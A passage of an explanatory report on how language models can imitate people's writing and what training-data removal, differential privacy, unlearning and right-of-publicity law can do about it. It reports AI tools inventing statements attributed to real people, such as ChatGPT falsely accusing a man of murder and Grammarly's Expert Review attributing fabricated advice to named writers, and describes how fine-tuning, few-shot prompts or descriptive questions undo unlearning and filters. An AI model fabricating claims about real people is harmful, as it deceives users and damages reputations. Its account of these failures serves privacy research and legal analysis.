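The Swiss makers of Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, applied opt-outs retroactively (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). In January 2025 they downloaded the robots.txt files of the million English-language sites and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text. They then removed the blocked content from every crawl since 2013, which cut the English data by about 8% and the multilingual data by about 4%. Apertus still rivalled or beat comparable open models on multilingual tests, so the loss seems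 tolerable.

The site's operator controls the opt-out, and the operator is often not the writer. A Reddit user can't edit Reddit's robots.txt file, and a novelist can block crawlers from her own website but not from fan sites that quote her. Even a blogger's opt-out may reflect the default settings of the company that hosts the blog, a problem that *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also kept every site whose robots.txt file they couldn't retrieve, treating the lack of a recorded opt-out as permission.

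The Apertus team then used software to find text that looked like email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each match with a neutral marker. The software skipped mathematical text and code, where such patterns often match something harmless. Suppose Marta, the veterinary nurse, posts her email address along with her job, her home town and a long complaint about a cat that bites. The filter removes the email address but leaves in everything that would help someone imitate her.

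A stricter filter could try to remove whole documents about a person. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested document filtering on hazardous biology, as a safeguard that would be hard to undo by tampering with an open model. In the milder of its two versions, a list of terms flagged documents and a trained classifier decided which of them to drop, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of training. A person is harder to filter out than a subject, because a list containing Marta's name would miss everything she wrote under a pseudonym and flag documents about other people called Marta.

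Rewriting texts before training might weaken the personal style in them. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of recent Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming the account fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. They disguised new comments, not training data, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of rewriting a training set, but it suggests that much of what identifies a person would remain.

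None of these measures changes a model that already exists. The developers of the Italian model EngGPT2 accept copyright complaints by email, but they remove the data only from future versions (*EngGPT2*, 2026). Desai and colleagues point out that deleting posts from the web doesn't change existing models either.

### Duplicates and exact wording

A model is more likely to memorize a passage word for word if it appears many times in the training data. Developers therefore remove duplicates, which also saves computation. If 400 websites carry the same interview with a novelist, the model might train on only one copy. But removing duplicates does little when a person makes the same points in different words, and in the *Hubble* experiments, models learned more from such paraphrases than from exact copies.

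Developers also repeat some documents on purpose because they consider them good. Google's team did this for VaultGemma (discussed below), whose training data could include the same document up to seven times.

Apertus was also trained with a safeguard against recitation called the Goldfish objective, which leaves about 2% of the word fragments out of the prediction task. The model never practises predicting those fragments, so it tends to make a mistake when it reaches one while reciting. To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from old books into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They report that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of the passages that appeared 128 times.

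The Goldfish objective would stop an impersonator from extracting an author's sentences verbatim from the model. But the model still trains on 98% of her words, which is plenty to learn how she writes.

### Differential privacy during training

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Let *M* be a training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except for one piece of text. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models,

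P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a larger ε allows the piece of text more influence. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit set by ε. If both are 0, the text makes no difference.

The training software caps how strongly each piece of text can adjust the model's weights. It then adds random noise to the combined adjustment from a large batch, which hides the contribution of any one piece.

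Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε = 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, no single piece of text can make any outcome more than about 7.4 times as likely. Suppose a model trained without a certain page about Marta would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing her phone number in reply to some prompt. With that page in the training data, the chance is at most about 7.4 in a million.

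VaultGemma protects individual sequences of 1,024 word fragments, not individual people, so if the number appears in *k* sequences, the factor grows to about e^(*k*ε).

| Sequences with Marta's number | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a million |
| 3 | 403 times | 403 in a million |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | No useful limit |

Seven copies of a document are enough to make the guarantee worthless in this example, and VaultGemma's training data could include that many. A Reddit user with 500 comments of 200 words each would fill about 130 sequences. The user's style would be present in all of them, so the guarantee offers no meaningful protection against a model learning how a prolific person writes. A developer could instead treat everything one person wrote as a single unit, but would then need to know who wrote what and would have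 to restrict prolific writers' text much more tightly.

The guarantee describes the worst case, so real protection can be stronger. Google's researchers took about a million passages from the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorized some text. The test did not cover style or facts restated in different words.

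Private training makes models much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11% on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 6% for the much older GPT-2. Google's researchers estimate that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how accurate the models' statements were. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B, because VaultGemma used the training data and recipe of the earlier Gemma 2.

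### Unlearning a named person

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without the data would reliably achieve this, but it takes far too much compute to do for every deletion request.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. The researchers gave each method only the person's name. They had the model generate text about the person, then trained it against that text. The scores below measure how closely Llama 3 8B's answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers removed one at a time.

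| Method | Facts about the person (lower is better) | Related facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Making text about the person less probable | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Teaching the model to avoid such text as a bad answer | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Teaching the model to say it doesn't know | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| An instruction in the prompt, with no training | 12.8 | 55.7 |

The best method that changed the weights removed about two-thirds of the recall, but it also damaged related knowledge and lowered the model's score on general trivia from 53.5 to 41.2.

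Some of the apparent forgetting was only the model declining to answer. When the researchers taught it to say it didn't know, its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so it still had most of the facts.

Removing many people at once was even harder. The method in the table's second row began to wreck the model when the researchers applied it to 30 people together, and the method in the third row couldn't remove groups of people without harming other knowledge. Both results come from small models and methods more than two years old, but a developer with a billion users would have to handle far more than 30 requests.

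Fine-tuning can also bring back removed knowledge. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested this in *RepSelect* on three newer open models with five datasets, including RWKU. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on similar material that left out the test questions, and recorded the highest probability the model then gave to the correct answers. Five widely used unlearning methods had little lasting effect. They mostly changed parts of the network that also handle general content, and fine-tuning readily restores those parts.

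Sondej and colleagues' own method leaves those shared parts alone and changes only what is specific to the unwanted material. Its lasting effect was 4 to 40 times that of the best rival in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the models' general knowledge scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the originals. This is good evidence that unlearning can last even when an attacker fine-tunes the model.

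A few examples in the prompt can undo weaker unlearning methods. On biology questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.511 after one standard method when the prompt contained five related examples, almost the same as the untouched model's 0.517. With the new method, it scored 0.001. Sondej and colleagues didn't run this test on facts about people.

Methods that remove facts about a person from a model may not remove its ability to imitate that person's style. A method can target the fact that King wrote *The Shining*, but his style consists mostly of ordinary words and sentence patterns that other writers also use, in different proportions. A method designed to preserve shared content might therefore preserve much of his style. This is a conjecture, since neither study tested whether a model could still imitate a person's style.

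### Blocking a name

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that blocks any reply containing a certain name. The filter takes little work to add, takes effect immediately and is easy to remove. It suits cases where a chatbot keeps inventing accusations about someone, but it also blocks accurate answers about that person and about anyone else with the same name.

The filter is much less effective against imitation. A text message in Marta's style doesn't need to contain her name, and an impersonator can add a signature by hand. Filtering requests would catch "write like Stephen King" but not "write like the man who wrote *The Shining*". Jin and colleagues tried similar questions, which described a person and asked for the name, and found them among the more effective ways to extract knowledge from a model after unlearning.

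Instructing a model to act as if it doesn't know a person is more flexible than using a filter, and in RWKU it gave the lowest recall of the person on Llama 3. But recall of related knowledge also fell by more than a third. On the smaller Phi-3 model, the instruction lowered recall of the person only from 51.8 to 36.0. Neither a filter nor an instruction protects personal data once people can download the weights and run the model without it.

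### Message archives and chat logs

The important data about private people is in message archives. A company that connects an assistant to someone's messages could limit access to one conversation or to recent months, leave out messages by other people, or delete its searchable copy after each use. Wellyanto and colleagues note that the strongest public objection to one such product was that the other people in the conversations had never agreed to the connection.

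Time limits would have to be very strict to prevent imitation. That study's lead author wrote roughly 17,000 messages a year, or 500 in about eleven days. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models passed in a quarter of chats with only 500 examples per person. A short limit would protect old secrets much better than his style.

Leaving out other people's messages would protect Marta more, because a tool connected to her ex-boyfriend's phone could then search only what he wrote. It would also make the tool worse at legitimate tasks, such as drafting a reply to Marta, which requires reading what she wrote.

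Chat logs are a second way personal data can enter a model. If Marta's ex-boyfriend pastes her texts into a chatbot, the company may later train on them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared developers' policies at the time. Anthropic had announced that it would train on chats unless users opted out, and OpenAI and Microsoft also offered an opt-out. Google and Meta described no clear way to refuse. Where an opt-out exists, only the person typing can use it, so Marta can't use it to protect messages that somebody else pasted.

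Data minimization works better when the person being imitated controls the archive, because an impersonator has no reason to remove private or offensive messages. *I, Robot?* (2025) describes a man who built a personalized communication aid from his own messages. Before he uploaded them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, he removed those he didn't want to disclose and filtered out offensive ones. This protected his privacy and shaped what the model would write in his name.

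### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations may process only the personal data that their purpose requires, a rule called data minimization. People can also demand that an organization erase their data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. This right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression.

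Erasing personal data from a model's weights is much harder than erasing a row in a database, so it matters a great deal whether the weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this question in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through ordinary queries. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

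That test seems to require more than a chatbot refusing to recite personal data. If brief, inexpensive fine-tuning brings a person's details back, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the model still holds personal data. It is less clear how the test applies to style. A model that can write recognisably like a pseudonymous Reddit user has kept something about that user, but the opinion's summary refers only to extracting data, not to imitation.

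Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for training that doesn't require consent. Under the opinion, a developer must then show that the training is necessary for that interest and that there is no less intrusive way to pursue it. Regulators should look closely at how much personal data the training uses. A model like Apertus may matter here as an example of what developers can do with less data. Regulators also weigh the developer's interest against people's rights, including whether people could expect such a use and whether they know their data is online.

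If a developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remains in it, regulators decide case by case whether the developer may keep using the model. Another company that adopts the model should check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to prove that their methods for removing personal data work.

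Enforcement is slow. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely claimed a Norwegian man murdered two of his children. The answer gave his full name and included details resembling his real life. In October 2026, nineteen months after the complaint, Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reported that the case was with Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

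The case concerns the GDPR's duty of accuracy, and minimization would not have fully resolved it. Jansen points out that the model generated something new rather than reproducing an error in its training data. In Jansen's analysis, whether such an invention counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. By the same reasoning, an invented quotation that looks like a real statement by a politician would be more likely to count than an obvious parody.

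The rules may also become looser. In September 2026 the campaign group noyb published *AI: EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans*, about a leaked proposal by Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council. The proposal is not law, but by noyb's reading it would put AI companies' interests ahead of people's data rights.

The GDPR also doesn't cover purely personal or household activity. Marta's ex-boyfriend may fall outside it if he builds a chatbot from her messages and keeps it to himself. The company whose service he uses would still have to comply.

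### What a clean model can still imitate

The main objection to data minimization is that an impersonator can supply the target's writing later, through few-shot prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning, and the model needs no earlier knowledge of the target to use it. This objection is nearly decisive for private people. The imitations described in earlier sections that fooled acquaintances relied on private messages that the models had almost certainly never trained on, so keeping personal data out of training would not have helped.

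The objection is also strong for published authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues typically spent $81 fine-tuning a model to imitate a novelist. Anyone could fine-tune an open model that had not been trained on the novelist's books, though the results might be weaker, because GPT-4o, the model Chakrabarty and colleagues used, may already have memorized some of those books.

Minimization protects people more from an impersonator who has only a name. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote comments from usernames alone, it later named the target for 45% of the accounts it knew well and for none of those it didn't know. If removal could turn a known account into an unknown one, a stranger would have to collect the user's comments first. That takes effort, and the company running the model would be more likely to notice, because a prompt containing fifty of another person's posts looks more suspicious than a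 username. Removal could also stop the model from supplying facts the impersonator doesn't know, such as the name of a novelist's first editor.

But this comparison is between different people, and the people Opus knew may also have had more distinctive styles. A direct test would measure imitation of the same person before and after removing their data. The tests of Apertus, VaultGemma and the unlearning methods described above measure recitation, facts and general ability rather than imitation. A researcher could train two small models that differ only in whether their data includes one forum, then ask both to imitate the forum's regulars, with and without samples of their writing. Apertus would be a convenient starting point, since its makers published the scripts for rebuilding its training data.

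The invented scores for a well-known novelist in the earlier four-way test illustrate what removal might achieve. Her name alone closed 50% of the gap between a stranger's writing and hers, and her name together with three pages of her prose closed 60%. If removal worked perfectly, the first figure would fall to about 0%. The second might fall by only a third, to 40%, which is the figure for Marta, whom the model had never read about.

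Web search weakens even this protection, because an assistant that can search the web can find samples of a person's writing from their name alone, as long as the writing is still online. To stop strangers from imitating them by name, a Reddit user would need their posts removed from both the web and the model's weights.

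## What right-of-publicity law reaches

Once a company is selling an imitation of someone, removing their writing from the model's training data doesn't help, but they may be able to sue. The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or other marks of identity. In the United States it is mostly state law, and more than 30 states have a statute on it, according to *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026). Courts and legislatures developed these rules for names and faces in advertisements, so the rules protect a person's name much better than their writing style.

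### What a plaintiff must show

Under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice in the state, for advertising or trade, without written consent. Section 50 makes such use a misdemeanour. Section 51 lets the person sue for damages and a court order stopping the use. If the defendant acted knowingly, the jury may add exemplary damages as punishment. New York courts recognise no broader right for living people.

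California allows claims under both statute and common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Section 3344 of its Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on or in products, or to advertise or sell something, without prior consent. The defendant owes $750 or the person's actual losses, whichever is greater, plus profits from the use. Under common law, the plaintiff must show that the defendant, without consent, used their identity and appropriated their name or likeness to the defendant's advantage, and that this injured them. Courts have interpreted "identity" more broadly than the statute's list, so someone has at least an argument under common law if a company imitates their style without naming them.

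Neither state requires living plaintiffs to be famous. If a company sold a chatbot under the name and description of Marta, the veterinary nurse, she could sue even though few people have heard of her, but her damages might be small. Ordinary people bring such claims. Law360's *Spokeo Reaches $10M Settlement In Right Of Publicity Row* reports that Spokeo, a website that sells information about people, agreed to pay $10 million in a preliminary settlement with plaintiffs from nine states. The plaintiffs alleged that Spokeo had used their private information in teaser profiles to sell subscriptions.

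Other states have narrower laws. In a *New York Times* essay quoted by FlowingData, the journalist Julia Angwin points out that some protect only celebrities and some restrict only advertising. States also differ on whether rights continue after death, and for how long. New York's Sections 50 and 51 cover only living people, but a separate state law gives the heirs of performers and other people with commercially valuable identities rights for 40 years. California's equivalent lasts 70 years. Schneider notes that most courts apply the law of the state where the person whose identity is used lives, so one product can be subject to dozens of different rules.

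### Midler, Waits and imitation without copying

Lawsuits by two singers established that a company can break California law by imitating someone without using their name, picture or recordings. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent declined, the agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial didn't mention Midler.

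In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that section 3344 of the California Civil Code did not cover an imitation of Bette Midler's singing, because "voice" in the statute meant a person's actual voice and "likeness" meant a visual image. But the court allowed her claim under common law, because Ford's advertising agency had deliberately imitated a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

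*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) concerned a radio advertisement for Doritos. Tom Waits had publicly refused to do commercials, so the agency found a singer who could imitate his gravelly voice. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages on the voice claim, and the same appeals court upheld both.

The advertisers argued that the jury might have punished them merely for copying Waits's style. The appeals court rejected this because the trial judge had set a stricter test. People familiar with Waits's voice had to believe he was the singer, not just be reminded of him. An equivalent test for prose would measure whether readers who know an author's work believe she wrote the imitation. Most of the style tests described earlier, including the one in which readers preferred fine-tuned imitations of novelists, don't do this.

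A third case, *White v. Samsung* (1992), went further. Samsung advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game-show board. The robot looked nothing like the *Wheel of Fortune* presenter Vanna White, but viewers knew it represented her, and the court allowed her common-law claim. The setting identified White much more than the robot's features did. A company that never names Stephen King but advertises "new cases from Maine's master of horror" might therefore face a similar claim, even if the prose is a poor imitation of his.

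### Why copyright leaves style free

American copyright protects an author's particular words, and sometimes a detailed plot or a well-developed character. The statute excludes ideas, methods and concepts, and courts treat a general style in much the same way. A writer can use Hemingway's short sentences and plain vocabulary in a new story without infringing his copyright. If the first person to write in a certain manner could forbid others from using it, most genres could not have developed.

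The boundary is less clear when an imitation also copies text. Gemini's reuse of whole sentences from Amazon reviews could infringe copyright if the copied passages were long and original enough, though stock phrases would be too short and ordinary to qualify. If an imitation succeeds in entirely new words, the imitated author usually has no copyright claim over it.

Copyright may still apply to training, because a developer has to copy books to train on them. Two federal judges in California ruled on this in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him but suggested that training might be unlawful if a model flooded the market with competing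 books. Under his reasoning, a low-priced imitation that readers like could count against the developer, even though copyright doesn't protect style.

In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office considered whether the law should protect style itself. Artists had told the office that AI systems could produce endless work in their style and take their customers. The office took the complaint seriously but recommended leaving style out of any new federal law for now. It pointed out that copyright has long excluded style, and that existing laws already apply when an imitation copies a work too closely or misleads buyers about who made it.

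### Grammarly's Expert Review

The leading test of how publicity law applies to written imitation is a case Angwin brought on 11 March 2026 against Superhuman, which owns the writing assistant Grammarly. Romer-Friedman and Berman's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes Expert Review, a feature that attached the names of real writers, who had not been asked, to AI-generated editing advice. Grammarly launched it in August 2025 for subscribers paying $12 a month.

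A user who opened the feature saw messages that Grammarly was reading the text and finding experts to review it. Another message read "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and included a short account of her career. Her name then appeared beside particular passages with comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as inspired by her, and a button that inserted a sample of the proposed text into the document.

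Most of this advice was a poor imitation of its supposed source. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Newton describes trying the feature and getting a bland suggestion under the name of the technology journalist Kara Swisher, nothing like the blunt advice she often gives him. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) recounts that one suggestion under Angwin's name was to open a news article with an invented patient called Laura, a fabrication that could end a journalist's career.

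The poor quality doesn't help Grammarly much, because a plaintiff under the New York or California statute has to prove that the company used her name, not that it imitated her well. Bad advice may even strengthen her case by harming her reputation. The feature used hundreds of names. They included King, Steven Pinker and some fairly obscure academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

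Angwin is suing for misappropriation under California common law and for violations of section 3344 and New York's sections 50 and 51. In case those claims fail, she also claims unjust enrichment, meaning that Superhuman unfairly kept money it had made at the writers' expense. Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name appeared in the feature without consent. She is asking for damages, the company's profits from the feature and a court order against further violations.

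Superhuman first offered to let experts opt out by email, then disabled the feature on the day Angwin sued. That stops further use of the experts' names but doesn't resolve the claim for past use. In an interview described in Wilkins's *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent*, chief executive Shishir Mehrotra apologised for the feature but maintained that the legal claims had no merit. He argued that people who use someone's content should credit them, which requires using their name, and that calling this impersonation was "quite a big stretch". A support page also carried a disclaimer that the named experts were not affiliated with Grammarly and had not endorsed it.

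Mehrotra's argument would be strong if Grammarly had quoted and cited Angwin's published advice. It is much weaker when a model invents the advice, since crediting her for Laura attributes to her something she never wrote. He was also answering a charge the lawsuit doesn't depend on, because the statutes require Angwin to prove only that Superhuman used her name commercially without the required consent, not that anyone mistook the software for her.

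His other point, that very few people used the feature, matters more for how much money is at stake. At California's minimum of $750 each, 500 experts would receive only $375,000 in total, so a large award would probably depend on how much of Superhuman's subscription income came from the names. Fenlon (2026), in *First Grammarly cloned me without permission*, says the detector company GPTZero later offered him $2,000 to help build an AI reviewer based on his editing. At that rate, permission from 500 experts would have cost Superhuman $1 million.

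Choice of law may be the biggest weakness in the California claims. Angwin lives in New York, and if the court applies her home state's law, as is usual, she may have to rely on New York's sections 50 and 51. Her lawyers try to avoid this by arguing that Superhuman built and distributed the tool from its San Francisco headquarters. The New York claim is more secure, and they have proposed a separate subclass of New York residents for it.

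Lawfare argues that the feature would clearly violate Angwin's right of publicity if her allegations are accurate, and Authors Alliance also thinks existing law is probably enough (*Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law*, 2026). But as of December 2026 there appears to be no reported ruling on the company's defences in the case, which is listed before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York (Law360, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, 2026).

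### With a name, without one, and in a scam

The Grammarly case is unusually simple because Grammarly used names. The table applies the rules above to that case and two hypothetical ones. In the first hypothetical, Grammarly offers the same advice from an unnamed "investigative privacy reporter". In the second, Marta's ex-boyfriend texts her friend pretending to be Marta and asks for $300. The answers for the hypotheticals are predictions, since no court appears to have decided a case quite like either.

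| | Named expert in a paid tool | Recognisable style, no name | Scam text signed "Marta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected mark of identity | Name | None on either statute's list | Name |
| Advertising or trade | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| New York sections 50 and 51 | Likely violation | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |
| California section 3344 | Likely violation | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |
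| California common law | Likely violation | Possible if readers identify the person | Possible, but hardly worth pursuing |

The hardest case is imitating a writer's style without naming the writer. New York's statute covers a person's voice, but a court would most likely read that as the sound of someone speaking or singing, not as a writing style, because the statute lists voice alongside portrait and picture. The plaintiff must also be recognisable. In *Lohan v. Take-Two* (2018), New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated video game character could count as a portrait, but rejected the actress Lindsay Lohan's claim because the character was a generic young woman.

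California common law is more promising, but "Sharpen the opening" would not make anyone think of Angwin. A bestselling novelist would have a better case if a company fine-tuned a model on her books and advertised the result with prose that her readers believed she had written. That would resemble the imitation of Waits's voice, and Schneider warns companies that replicating a recognisable writing style is a risk even if they don't use the writer's name. Marta could hardly bring such a claim over her lowercase texts, because *Midler* protects widely known voices.

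In the scam, the ex-boyfriend uses Marta's name but sells nothing. California courts have described the common-law wrong as taking someone's identity for advantage "commercially or otherwise", so getting $300 by fraud might count. But Marta would have to find and sue him, and her friend is the one who lost the money.

The named-expert case is also less clear when the user supplies the name. Newton points out that anyone can ask a chatbot to edit a draft the way he would, and it will do so without his permission. He thinks Grammarly's conduct was worse because the company chose the people and sold access to their names. The same distinction probably matters legally. The developer of a general chatbot can argue that it sells a writing tool and that the user supplied Newton's name, but that argument is weaker if the developer advertises the chatbot's ability to imitate him.

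### Free expression, parody and transformative use

Publicity law can't give people control over everything written about them. In New York, news, commentary, satire and creative works generally don't count as advertising or trade, even when sold for profit. Courts interpret the news exception broadly. Angwin's lawyers cite *Finger v. Omni* (1990) on the purpose of the statute, but the plaintiffs in that case lost. A magazine had illustrated an article about fertility research with a photograph of a couple and their six children, who had no part in the research. New York's highest court held that a picture of a large family was related closely enough to the article's subject.

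A newspaper could therefore publish an AI-generated parody of Angwin's editing advice, or quote Expert Review's suggestions in an article about the tool. Superhuman might argue that its tool also provided information about how well-known writers work. A judge's response may depend on whether the tool seems more like a book about Angwin's methods or a paid service that uses her reputation. It seems more like the paid service because the suggestions were invented and her name appeared next to each comment.

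California courts ask whether the defendant transformed the person's identity by adding significant creative elements. In *Comedy III v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist sold T-shirts with realistic charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because the drawings were literal depictions whose value came mainly from the comedians' fame. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court protected a comic that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains.

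This defence weakens as an imitation becomes more accurate. A chatbot that reproduces a columnist's opinions, jokes and sentence rhythms as closely as possible resembles the charcoal drawings, while a story that makes the columnist a character in a fantastical plot would be easier to defend. A high likeness score could therefore help the plaintiff. An original novel in someone's style adds its own plot and characters, and free-speech protection is stronger for novels than for advertisements like those in *Midler* and *Waits*.

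Defendants can also argue preemption, which means that federal copyright law overrides a state claim that tries to control the same thing. The maker of Reface, an AI app that swaps users' faces into pictures and clips of other people, raised both defences when Kyland Young, a former reality-television contestant, sued it. According to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case in September 2023. The judge ruled that copyright did not preempt Young's claim, which concerned the commercial use of his likeness and not control of the copyright in the pictures. The judge also declined to find at that early stage that the app's use was transformative.

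Preemption is a bigger problem for a claim about prose style than for one about a face or a name. Midler overcame it partly because nobody can copyright the sound of a voice, but copyright does cover prose. A company sued for selling books in a novelist's style without using her name would argue that she wanted state law to give her protection that was deliberately left out of copyright law. Angwin's position is stronger because she claims control over her name, not over any text.

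A website that hosts chatbots made by its users may have a further defence. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from most liability for what other people post. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state publicity claims, so a celebrity suing over an unauthorised persona could get different results in different parts of the country. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's reply counts as the user's content or the company's.

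### Musicians' claims about identity taken in training

Angwin objects to names that users could see, but Jason Isbell and several other musicians are trying to extend identity claims to an earlier stage. In a proposed class action in Massachusetts, they accuse Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that they compare the company to the *Star Trek* villains who absorb other beings and erase their identities.

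If such a theory succeeded, it could matter a great deal for text. A model that has memorized a prolific Reddit user's habits has arguably extracted identifying attributes too, even if nobody asks it to imitate that user. But the plaintiffs would have to connect those attributes to a commercial use of each person's identity. A developer will reply that it trained on millions of works and sells a general tool, so customers aren't paying for any one person's identity.

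The musicians also have an advantage over writers, because courts since *Midler* have accepted that a singer's voice identifies the singer. A writer would first have to persuade a court that prose style identifies a person in the same way. A federal judge in New York has already applied publicity law to AI voices, in a case described in Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Two voice actors made recordings for people who turned out to work for Lovo, an AI voice company. The actors allege that Lovo used the recordings to make and sell clones of their voices. The judge let their publicity and contract claims proceed but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims.

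### Digital replica laws

New laws on AI imitations mostly strengthen protection for voices and appearances. The usual term in these laws for a computer-made imitation of a person is "digital replica." The table separates protection for a written imitation from protection for a name, because an ordinary publicity statute may already cover the name.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it adds | Does it cover writing style? |
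|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Signed in March 2024 | Simulated voices, and tools for making unauthorised replicas | No |
| California, A.B. 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Replicas of dead people's voices and appearances | No |
| California, S.B. 683 | In force since January 2026 | Court orders to stop violations of section 3344 | No, but helps when a company uses a name |
| New York, 2025 amendments | Signed in December 2025 | Replicas of dead performers, and labels on synthetic performers in advertising | No |
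| US Congress, NO FAKES Act | Awaiting a Senate committee vote in June 2026 | A national right over replicas of voice and appearance | No, in the 2025 version |
| Denmark, copyright reform | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | A right against realistic imitations of appearance and voice | No |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act was the first state law aimed at AI voice clones, according to Schneider. It covers simulations of a person's voice as well as the voice itself, which settles a question that Midler had to take to an appeals court. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. The tool provision doesn't include names or writing, so a tool that only writes text messages in Marta's manner would fall outside it.

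Schneider reads S.B. 683 as also extending "voice" and "likeness" in section 3344 to AI-generated reproductions. That would help a singer more than a novelist. A quick court order would be more useful to Angwin, because attaching someone's name to bad advice can do harm long before a trial.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right and require online services to take down unauthorised replicas after a complaint. The version that senators reintroduced in 2025 defines a replica as a highly realistic representation of a person's voice or visual likeness. Angwin criticises the bill because it would not cover the use of people's names in text services like Grammarly. She notes that another bill, the SAFE Act, would protect names, but only those of student athletes. She calls for a broader federal right of publicity that covers names in commercial products, though Lawfare describes her as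 calling for legislation such as NO FAKES.

Writers' organisations disagree about whether to fix the bill or drop it. The Authors Guild supports a federal law and wants Congress to add explicit protection for authors' names (Authors Guild, *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*). *NO FAKES 2025* (Xu, 2025), published by the Authors Alliance, argues that the bill sacrifices authors' free expression to industry control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also opposes the bill, warning in *Tell Congress* (2026) that it would create a property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style" and cover lawful speech. The definition in the 2025 text doesn't mention style, so Angwin's reading fits the wording better on that point. If Congress did protect style, EFF's objection would be far stronger, since much of literature borrows from earlier writers.

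Denmark's government has proposed putting the protection into copyright law, which is unusual. Anyone, famous or not, could object to realistic digital imitations of personal characteristics such as their face and voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last for the person's life and 50 years afterwards. A separate provision would protect performances by artists. Neither provision is designed for a written message that merely sounds like someone.

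### Fraud and impersonation laws
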